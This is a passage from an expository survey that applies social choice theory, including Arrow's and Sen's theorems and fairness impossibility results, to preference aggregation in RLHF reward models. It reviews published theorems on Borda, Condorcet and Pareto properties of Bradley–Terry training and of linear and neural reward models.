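One proof uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if, for every pair of alternatives x and y, the collective ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do. By the Pareto principle, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

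The proof begins by showing that a group is decisive if it prevails against everyone else on one pair in a single profile. Suppose that on some profile the members of a group G rank x above y, all others rank y above x, and the collective ranks x above y. Now consider a profile in which G's members rank x, y, z in that order, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The collective ranks x above y by independence and y above z by the Pareto principle, so it ranks x above z. The voters outside G could order x and z either way, so by independence the collective ranks x above z whenever G's members do. A similar profile, with z above x on every ballot, shows that G can also force z above y. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, so G is decisive.

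Next, split a decisive group into two parts, A and B, and suppose the voters have these rankings:

| Members of A | Members of B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | z |
| y | z | x |
| z | x | y |

All members of A and B rank y above z, so the collective does too. If the collective ranks x above z, it agrees with A against everyone else, so A is decisive. If it doesn't, it ranks z at least level with x, and therefore y above x. Only B's members prefer y to x, so B is decisive. With 55 voters, repeating this split at most 54 times leaves a decisive group of one voter, who is the dictator.

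### What follows for the proposed reading

By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship satisfies both independence and unanimity when there are three or more alternatives, and a dictatorship violates anonymity. Under the proposed reading, interpretability requires independence, alignment requires unanimity and lack of bias requires anonymity, so no system could have all three properties. But voters can check and explain a Borda count even though it violates independence, so Arrow's theorem does not prove that interpretability conflicts with alignment.

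Hornischer and Terzopoulou's axioms concern sets of winners rather than rankings, but the result is the same. Any rule that satisfies their versions of both axioms on every profile always elects one particular voter's favourite. A set of winners has no order that could be inconsistent, so the proof relies instead on requiring every profile to have at least one winner. On the profile in the table, with any further alternatives at the bottom of all ballots, only x or y can win. If x wins, A's support alone was enough for x to eliminate z. If only y wins, B's support alone was enough for y to eliminate x.

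The Condorcet principle conflicts with independence even more directly. Suppose three voters rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If all three move z to the bottom, x becomes the Condorcet winner and y must lose. No voter has changed their order of x and y, so by independence y must also lose on the original profile. The same reasoning excludes z and x, so no alternative can win.

A rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and nobody otherwise, would satisfy all five axioms. A chatbot could imitate this rule by declining to answer whenever the annotators' preferences produce no Condorcet winner. But declining is itself a response, and annotators may prefer another response to it.

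### Nearly satisfying the axioms

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often a rule must fail. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) points out that with three alternatives and n voters, the theorem guarantees only one bad profile among 6^n. For 55 voters with random rankings, the guaranteed probability of failure is about 10^−43. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) notes that if failures could be so rare, one might argue that the theorem doesn't hold in practice.

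In 2002 the mathematician Gil Kalai studied voting rules that satisfy independence and are balanced, meaning that with random ballots either alternative in a pair is equally likely to come out ahead. He showed that unless such a rule is close to a dictatorship, it produces an intransitive outcome, such as a cycle, with at least some fixed positive probability, however many people vote. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) summarises the result.

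Elchanan Mossel's *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (journal version 2012) removed the assumption of balance. A rule that satisfies independence and is almost always transitive must agree on nearly all profiles with a rule that is always transitive. For three alternatives, the always-transitive rules are those that copy or reverse one voter's ranking and those that always put a particular alternative first or last. According to *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010), a rule that differs on a share ε of profiles from every dictatorship and from every rule that violates unanimity is intransitive with probability at least a constant times ε³.

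These theorems require full independence and measure how often results are intransitive, whereas a network that names winners usually violates independence. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) connects the two cases. Its proof turns a rule that names one winner into a method of comparing pairs. To compare a and b, the method keeps each voter's order of the two, redraws the rest of each ballot at random, and ranks first whichever of the two wins more often. These comparisons satisfy independence because they depend only on how voters order the two alternatives. If the original rule seldom depended on irrelevant alternatives, the comparisons are also almost always transitive, and the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem apply.

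For a network that names one winner from random ballots, a score very close to 100% on independence would therefore be a warning, because it implies that either one voter decides nearly everything or some alternative hardly ever wins. A score of 30% does not imply that either is true.

How well a network scores on an axiom also depends on which ballots are sampled. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* examines voters whose rankings are correlated. While the correlation is weak, rules that satisfy the axioms still produce intransitive results with substantial probability. Once it is strong enough, the chance that pairwise majority produces an intransitive result becomes exponentially small in the number of voters. A network tested on voters who mostly agree could therefore score well on independence without being close to a dictatorship.

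### How often common rules violate independence

In a 2020 study of elections with three alternatives, Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman reported that Borda satisfies independence more often than Copeland, and Copeland more often than Plurality. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, extended this comparison of 13 rules to elections with up to six alternatives. For each profile and each pair of alternatives, they generated 500 random profiles that kept the number of voters preferring each alternative of the pair the same, and counted a violation if the pair's collective order changed in any of them. The table gives the percentage of profiles with a violation when there are 100 voters and every tally of rankings is equally likely. Ranked pairs, the last rule, accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would create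 a cycle.

| Rule | Three alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 99.9% |
| Ranked pairs | 76% | 98.5% |

With five or more alternatives, these rules violate independence on practically every profile. The figures are for collective rankings. The version of independence for sets of winners is easier to satisfy, because it concerns only whether a loser can overtake a winner.

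Pandit and Cutrone find more violations than Dougherty and Heckelman did, around 20 percentage points more for Copeland. They also refute Dougherty and Heckelman's claim that Copeland can't violate independence when a majority of voters have identical rankings. Their counterexample has three voters. The five-voter profile used earlier is also a counterexample, because three of its voters have the same ranking and Copeland violates independence on it.

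Pairwise majority, which ranks each pair of alternatives by majority vote, always satisfies independence and the Pareto principle but can produce cycles. With 100 voters, its results are intransitive on 7% of profiles with three alternatives and 78% with six. By this count, giving up transitivity does less harm than giving up any of Arrow's other conditions.

Counting violations does not show how severe they are. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures severity by removing one candidate at a time and counting how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. On the familiar five-voter profile, Borda ranks b first, a second and c third. Removing c moves a above b, while removing a or b leaves the order of the other two unchanged. Two of the three comparisons are preserved, so Borda scores 2/3. Plurality and Copeland get a perfect score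 on this profile.

Sana and colleagues replace unanimity with a score for respecting majorities. The score depends on M, the share of voters who agree with the collective ranking on the pair where that share is smallest. It is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. Borda ranks b above a although only two of the five voters agree, so M is 0.4 and the score is 0.4/0.6, again 2/3. They also prove a version of Arrow's theorem for these measures. If a rule's independence score is 1 and its majority score is above 0 on every profile, the rule is a dictatorship.

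In 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda scored highest on both measures among five rules, ahead of Plurality, two forms of approval voting and the single transferable vote. None of the five is designed to follow pairwise majorities, and a rule designed to do so could score higher on the second measure. Still, Borda's success shows that a rule's performance depends heavily on how it is scored. With four candidates, Borda violates independence on nearly every simulated profile, but its violations on real ballots are comparatively mild.

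Hornischer and Terzopoulou also cite Robert Powers as showing that an anonymous rule satisfies independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time with three voters and three alternatives. But according to its title and abstract, Powers (2007), *The Number of Times an Anonymous Rule Violates Independence*, gives bounds on violations. A simple rule confirms that 25.5% can't be the maximum share of profiles on which independence is satisfied. The rule ranks alternatives by pairwise majority if that gives no cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, it gives the ranking a, b, c, and in the reverse cycle it gives a, c, b. This rule is anonymous, respects unanimity and violates independence only when exactly one voter ranks a above b or exactly one ranks a above c. It therefore satisfies independence on 90 of the 216 profiles, or 42%.

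The figures can't be shares of profiles with violations either, because Borda violates independence on about 97% of random profiles of this size. They presumably count violations over a finer unit, such as pairs of profiles. Whatever the unit, they are not comparable with satisfaction degrees.

### Unanimity against individual rights

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and at most one of them will read it.

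| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude would rather not, which excludes "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it, which excludes "Nobody reads it". Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle excludes "Lewd reads it", the only remaining option. Sen proved that no rule can work on every profile, satisfy the Pareto principle and give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of alternatives. The theorem does not assume independence.

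The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. Discounting these preferences protects individual rights but weakens the Pareto principle. Someone who wants to keep the principle can instead let the two agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will give it up. Dougherty and Edward calculated in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox* that the conflict becomes more likely as the number of people grows, even though large groups seldom agree unanimously.

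### Arguments that aligned AI is impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF. Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train AI systems while treating every annotator equally. Mishra also concluded from Sen's theorem that no democratic method can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and therefore that no AI system can be aligned with everyone.

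Arrow's theorem excludes equal treatment of annotators only in combination with the Pareto principle, independence and a transitive ranking for every profile. Borda and many other rules treat all annotators equally, so the conclusion drawn from Arrow is too strong. Hornischer and Terzopoulou summarise Mishra's result as a proof that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally, which is wrong for the same reason.

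Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem has three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. Annotator A ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. Annotator B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. In Mishra's account, respecting individual preferences means ranking "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". These rankings don't conflict, since the model can answer "not fascist". A contradiction appears if A has the right to decide between "fascist" and "not fascist", and B has the right to decide between "not fascist" and "complicated". Even then, it is doubtful that anyone has a private right to decide what a chatbot tells other people about a party.

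Mishra concludes that developers should publish the voting rules they use and align models with specific groups of users. The case for publishing the rules is sound without any impossibility theorem, because different rules can turn the same judgments into different models. Aligning models with specific groups helps when a response affects only the user who asked for it.

*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) applies Arrow's argument to learning algorithms. The voters become environments, such as hospitals that each hold their own data, and the alternatives become models, which each environment ranks by their error. Muandet sets four requirements: the algorithm must choose a model that is better in every environment, its choice must depend only on how each environment ranks the available models, rescaling an environment's errors must not change the choice, and no single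 environment may dictate the result. With three or more environments, no algorithm that makes consistent choices can meet all four. Such an algorithm can meet the first three only by minimising the error in one environment and ignoring the rest.

Averaging avoids this result because it uses the size of the errors as well as the ranking of the models in each hospital. Suppose model f has error rates of 1%, 1% and 10% in three hospitals, and model g has 2%, 2% and 5%. Averaging selects g. If f's error rate in the third hospital were 6%, averaging would select f, although the ranking in each hospital would be the same. Muandet's second requirement forbids the choice from changing when the rankings do not. This makes sense if errors cannot be compared between hospitals, which Muandet identifies as the main obstacle. But if an error harms patients equally in every hospital, there is good reason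 to take the size of the differences into account.

The same reply applies to Arrow's theorem. If a system had people's utilities on a common scale, it could rank alternatives by total utility. That method satisfies anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle, and its ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's utilities for those two. But the utilities are hard to measure, since comparisons reveal them imperfectly at best.

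Critics can also object that both theorems require a rule to handle every conceivable profile. If annotators' preferences have some structure, the profiles that cause trouble may never occur. Finally, RLHF goes beyond a ranking to train a policy, the language model's way of choosing responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that the policy is what counts, and that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the policy trained on it does not. They add that reward models must generalise to responses nobody has judged, so theorists must restate the axioms for that setting.

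### Conflicts within fairness

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and independently Alexandra Chouldechova, proved impossibility theorems about fairness between groups. They explain the dispute over COMPAS, the program that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those labelled high-risk who do, and t the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk. Chouldechova showed that the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels high-risk must be

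p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 75% of those labeled high-risk reoffend (v) and 60% of those who reoffend are labeled high-risk (t), but 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, the program labels 40 people high-risk, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who don't reoffend. In the second, it labels 16 people high-risk, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5%. A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to get one in the first group.

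Kleinberg and colleagues studied risk scores rather than labels. They set three conditions: a given score must correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend must be equal across groups, and the average score of people who don't must also be equal across groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

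The conflicting axioms in Arrow's theorem stand for different ideals, while the conflicting conditions here are all versions of fairness. "Fairness" therefore doesn't name a single property that a system could maximise. Arrow's conflict would disappear if utilities could be compared across people, but the conflict here follows arithmetically from unequal rates, so no information about people's preferences can remove it.

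### Restricting the profiles

One way around Arrow's theorem is to show that the profiles that cause the conflict don't occur. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If five annotators' ideals are 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, a 200-word answer beats every other by majority vote. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle, so pairwise majority satisfies all five axioms.

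Miller (2018) argues in *Reflections on Arrow's theorem and voting rules* that every real voting rule is vulnerable to strategic voting and to spoilers (candidates who change the result without winning), but that pairwise majority is vulnerable to neither, apart from the problem of cycles. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) supports this by proving that majority rule satisfies a set of standard axioms on a wider range of restricted domains than essentially any other rule.

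Chatbot responses also differ in tone, accuracy and caution, and with two or more dimensions majority cycles can return. Developers would need evidence that their annotators' preferences have a structure that rules out these cycles. They would also need a different test of independence, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test reshuffles each ballot and keeps only the order of one pair. The reshuffled ballots include rankings that are not single-peaked, so the test would penalise a network for its behaviour on ballots that no annotator would submit.

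### Weakening independence

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, allows every preference profile and relaxes independence instead. Maskin sees the axiom mainly as a way to prevent spoilers and vote splitting. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump. Plurality rule elects Trump, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich.

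Maskin's weaker condition is enough to exclude this. It requires two profiles to give the same collective order of x and y only if each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. If the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, their ballots still have nobody between Kasich and Trump, so the collective order of the two must not change, but under Plurality it does.

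If voter 1 in the five-voter profile moves c from the bottom to the top, c is still not between a and b, so Maskin's condition requires the order of a and b to stay the same. It does under Borda, but Plurality and Copeland go from a victory for a to a tie. In the earlier example, where Borda violated Arrow's axiom, c moved into the gap between a and b on three ballots and out of it on two, so Maskin's condition allows the result to change.

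The justification for the weaker condition is that a voter's ranking can indicate strength of preference. If an observer can't tell the alternatives apart in advance, the expected difference in utility between x and y is larger when a voter ranks z between them than when z is above or below both. Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with anonymity, neutrality and some mild requirements on how the rule responds to changes and combines groups of voters. The result depends on those further requirements. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the weaker condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda.

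Bradley–Terry training with complete comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, so it already meets Maskin's weakened independence condition. But Borda violates the Condorcet principle. Maskin's condition also loses the link to interpretability, because people can no longer understand the ranking of two alternatives without considering the others.

The argument from strength of preference is also weak for generated text. In the earlier example of near-duplicate answers, three annotators ranked b, c, a. Adding a paraphrase of c put a second alternative between b and a, and b overtook a even though nobody's preference for b had become stronger. Maskin's observer can't distinguish the alternatives, but developers often know that one is a copy of another.

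### Choosing among the axioms

When axioms cannot all hold together, designers can rank them by importance. In 2023 Marie Christin Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a procedure called Voting by Axioms, which goes down an ordered list and applies the first axiom that leaves only one outcome for the given profile. With the Condorcet principle first and a Borda requirement second, for example, it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses the Borda rule otherwise.

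Abramowitz and Mattei show that a rule built this way may satisfy none of the axioms on the list. Suppose there are only two profiles. The first axiom requires outcome 1 on the first profile and permits outcomes 1 and 2 on the second. The second axiom permits outcomes 2 and 3 on the first profile and requires outcome 3 on the second. The procedure follows the first axiom on the first profile, choosing outcome 1, and the second axiom on the second profile, choosing outcome 3. The resulting rule violates both axioms.

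Designers could prevent this by discarding every outcome that a higher axiom forbids, but on the second profile no remaining outcome would satisfy the lower axiom. Independence makes the task even harder because the winners it forbids on one profile depend on the winners the rule selects on others, so designers can't choose winners for each profile separately.

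## Theorems about reward models trained on human comparisons

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take every voter's ranking of every alternative as input. Developers train reward models on much less information, because each annotator compares only a few responses. The model must also score responses that nobody has compared. Since 2023, researchers have proved several results about which axioms can still hold under these conditions.

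### From elections to reward models

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* compares the two settings point by point.

| | Election | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | A sample from an unlimited range of prompts and responses |
| Input | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few options per evaluator |
| Output | One or several winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
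| Evaluation | Axioms or distortion, for these voters and options | Accuracy of the scores, or quality of the trained model, on all prompts |

Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a reward model must generalise: from the responses annotators judged to new responses, from the developers' prompts to users' prompts, and from the annotators to the wider public. Anyone stating an axiom for reward models therefore has to specify whether it covers only the comparisons in the data or also unseen ones.

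*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* adapts unanimity and the Condorcet principle to reward models. It represents each response by a list of numerical features and each voter by a list of weights, and a voter's valuation of a response is the weighted sum of its features. Unanimity then requires that if every voter in the population values response y more than ε above y′, the reward of y must also be more than ε above that of y′. The threshold ε excludes trivial differences. The new Condorcet condition requires the same gap in reward whenever the voters' average valuation of y is more than ε above that of y′.

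However, the average effect of a change can be negative even when a majority benefits. In the earlier example, a change benefits 51 people by 0.1 each and harms 49 by 1 each, so the average effect is −0.44. The original Condorcet principle requires this change to win, whereas the rewritten one requires it to lose. The rewritten condition also implies the rewritten unanimity, and a reward model can satisfy both by using the average of all voters' weights, so no impossibility theorem rules them out. But developers would have to know how strongly people feel, which they can infer only imperfectly from single comparisons.

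Most later work kept the majority version, so its results concern who prefers what and not by how much.

### Bradley–Terry rewards and Borda scores

Earlier examples relied on the fact that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score. The proof is short. Take one prompt, and suppose that training can give each response any reward at all. Let D(y) be the share of y among the responses sampled for comparison, and P(y, z) the share of people who prefer y to z. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), training minimises

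−Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

over all pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ D(z) P(y, z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

where both sums run over z. The left side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly sampled response. The right side is the model's prediction of that chance. It increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

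In the five-voter profile, 60% of the voters prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c. The fitted rewards instead predict 42% and 78%, which add up to the same total of 120%.

The equation goes back to 1929 work by Ernst Zermelo, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to RLHF. That paper studies "hidden context", information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. A single reward has to combine the judgments from all these contexts, and by the theorem, it does so using Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves a simpler version of the theorem, without the penalty that keeps rewards finite.

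The theorem implies that training with unrestricted rewards satisfies the Pareto principle but not the Condorcet principle. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it, so y has a higher Borda score than z. In the five-voter profile, however, training ranks b above the Condorcet winner a.

That failure depends on how developers sample responses. If c makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, b's wins over c count for less, and a ranks first. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one ranks higher however the shares change.

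### Rewards with shared parameters

A real reward model can't give each response its own reward. It computes all rewards from the same parameters, so changing one changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is linear:

r(y) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the features of y, and training chooses the weights θ. A reward model has this form when its developers freeze a language model's internal representation of the text and train only a final layer. Each voter's ranking also comes from some set of weights, which the developers don't know.

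A linear reward model can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the model cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings. Ge and colleagues therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it.

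Ge and colleagues prove that, even with this concession, a linear reward trained by minimising a convex loss can violate both the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. A loss is convex if each further unit of error adds at least as much to the loss as the previous one. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and most common alternatives.

Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In the following version, two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 3) and one third have weights (−1, 0). The last column gives the best Bradley–Terry fit, whose weights are about (0.42, 0.09).

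| Response | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but c has the higher reward. The two groups disagree about the other fourteen pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. They are best explained by a reward that rises with the first feature, which puts c′ below c. The majority's own ranking is one that a linear reward can produce, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency. (The published proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), under which that group would prefer c. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected, as the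 weights (1, 3) do here.)

### Reversing a preference nobody disputes

Disagreement between voters isn't essential. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with one voter and three responses, where the only restriction is that the weight vector has length 1 (θ₁² + θ₂² = 1).

Suppose the voter's weights are proportional to (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their values to the voter are proportional to 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter ranks them a, c, b. A reward with weights (θ₁, θ₂) puts c above b only if θ₂ > θ₁. But a is far from both b and c, almost entirely along the first feature, so training can greatly reduce the loss on the two comparisons involving a by making θ₁ large. Since b and c are close together, ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

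The best weights are about (1.00, 0.06), with a total loss of 1.34. They give c a reward of −0.09, below b's reward of 0, although the only voter prefers c to b. Among weights that don't put b above c, the lowest loss is 1.49.

Without the limit on length, training could multiply the voter's own weights by a very large number and bring the loss on all three comparisons close to zero. With several voters, disagreement imposes a similar limit. If one voter prefers y to z and another prefers z to y, a large difference between their rewards in either direction produces a high loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, which training allocates to the comparisons that are most common or span the longest distances.

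### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both axioms. Their example for degree d has two features, three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Two responses lie very close together. All voters prefer the first to the second, but they disagree about every other pair. The remaining responses lie where one simple reward fits all the disputed comparisons as well as any rewards could, but that reward ranks the close pair in the wrong order. A polynomial of the given degree has too few coefficients to correct this order without losing accuracy on the other comparisons.

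They prove a similar Pareto failure for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The layer can have any fixed width of two or more, and the network's parameters must stay within a suitable finite range. The construction uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

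These proofs fix the size of the model first and then choose the responses, so there are always more responses than the model can fit freely. The problem disappears when there are few enough responses. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of d + 1 or fewer responses, barring special alignments among them. A language model can generate far more responses than that, so the theorems apply in principle, but they don't establish how often real data resemble the constructions in the proofs.

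More features can also reveal majority cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's loss above the unavoidable minimum into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as identical, and the other from preferences that no single scale can express. They argue that a richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second.

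Their example has three responses in a cycle, with two thirds of people preferring each to the next. All the excess loss comes from missing information if the representation can't distinguish the first response from the third, and from the cycle if it distinguishes all three. But in both cases the best fit gives every response the same reward, and the excess loss is about 0.057 for each pair. A finer representation allows every reward that a coarser one does, so the best possible fit can't get worse. In experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. An increase beyond that point presumably reflects how the rewards were fitted.

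### Evenly spread comparisons

Since uneven comparisons cause the problem, developers might fix the data instead of the model. In the linear setting, only the difference between two responses matters. Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, linear rewards satisfy the Pareto principle, even for pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

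For Bradley–Terry training, a short calculation shows why. Let s be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss on the comparison is

log(1 + e^−s) = log(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)) − s/2

The first term on the right doesn't depend on which of the two responses the voter prefers. With evenly spread directions, its total depends only on the length of θ. For a voter whose weights are v, scaled to length 1, the second terms add up to a negative multiple of θ·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. The best direction for θ is therefore

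v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

If all voters prefer one response to another, their difference x satisfies vᵢ·x > 0 for every voter i, so the sum of the vᵢ also ranks the two correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the result for a wide class of convex losses. They show that if θ gets a unanimous comparison wrong, some rotation brings it closer to every vᵢ at once, which reduces the loss.

The formula also shows why pairwise majority consistency still fails. Suppose 51% of voters have weights in one direction and 49% in a perpendicular direction. The majority ranking always matches that of the 51%, so the axiom requires θ to point in exactly their direction. Training returns the average, which is 44 degrees away. If 2% of the voters switched from the larger group to the smaller, the axiom would require θ to turn by 90 degrees, while the average would barely move. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom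 is desirable here, and a compromise seems better than ignoring nearly half the voters.

Unequal lengths can bring back Pareto violations even when the comparisons' directions are evenly spread, so developers need to rescale all comparisons to equal length. Rescaling is easy, but covering all directions is much harder when a representation has hundreds of features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The paper leaves open how many comparisons would be enough.

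### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results mainly to training from written principles, which they treat as the voters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares responses according to a list of such principles.

The Pareto principle then applies much more often. If preferences were random, 55 annotators would almost never be unanimous about a pair of responses, but three principles would agree on a quarter of all pairs. The assumption of linear voters is also more plausible. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some abstract concepts correspond to directions in a language model's internal representation, and toxicity is more likely than one person's taste to be such a concept.

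A violation of the Pareto principle overrules every annotator if the voters are annotators. If the voters are principles, the reward model might score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. This overrules nobody directly, but the model's scores don't follow the standard its developers wrote down. Most objections to the Pareto principle carry less weight in this second case, since principles have no private interests.

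However, the list may be incomplete, just as a vote may leave out people it affects. If the list includes harm to the user but not to others, the Pareto principle could still favour an answer that reveals a stranger's address.

Majority axioms make much less sense for principles than for people. If an answer to a question about explosives is slightly more helpful and honest than a refusal but far more dangerous, it wins by two principles to one. Developers usually want a severe harm to outweigh small gains, and giving each principle one vote prevents that.

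### Majority-vote labels

With human annotators, developers can satisfy the Condorcet principle by changing the labels. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes having several annotators judge each pair and training only on the majority's choice. Each share P(y, z) in the Borda proof then becomes 1 or 0. If training includes every pair equally often, a response's score is the number of majority contests it wins, so training follows Copeland's rule.

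In the five-voter profile, a then gets the highest reward. With complete rankings and unrestricted rewards, the method satisfies the Pareto principle, the Condorcet principle and pairwise majority consistency. However, a 51 to 49 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce labels to majority votes, treating disagreement as noise.

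Xiao and colleagues also ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They answer that usually only one person labels each comparison, because a second label would double the cost. The data then contain no split votes, so ordinary training coincides with the majority-vote version. They prove that, with one label per comparison, ordinary training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet principle. It can still violate the Pareto principle, because the labels for a single prompt may form a cycle, and all the responses in a cycle get equal rewards.

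This explanation depends on what "majority" means, because with one label per pair the majority is a single annotator. Suppose 60% of the public prefer y to each of three other responses, making y the public's Condorcet winner, and a different random annotator labels each pair. The chance that y wins all three comparisons is 0.6³, or 22%. Otherwise, training can satisfy the axiom on the labels and still rank another response above y.

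Having one annotator rank all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did in 2022 with four to nine responses at a time, is no better. In the earlier profile where x is every voter's second choice, x is the Condorcet winner, but no annotator would rank it first. Training on one person's ranking reproduces that person's preferences, so the result for that prompt resembles a dictatorship.

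The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so if ten people each label a different one of ten similar prompts, the effect is much like all ten voting on one prompt. The votes are then split again, and the model again tends to follow Borda. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success may be that annotators agree on many questions, in which case most reasonable methods give the same answer.

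### Enforcing the axioms on linear rewards

Majority-vote labels help less when the reward is linear. Ge and colleagues prove that these labels guarantee pairwise majority consistency but not the Pareto principle. No rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote can guarantee the Pareto principle for linear rewards. If no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference, and the winners alone don't show which preferences are unanimous.

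Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills a ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses from highest to lowest Copeland score and chooses the first that some linear reward can place there without changing the positions already filled or reversing a unanimous preference. In the six-response example, the rule produces the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

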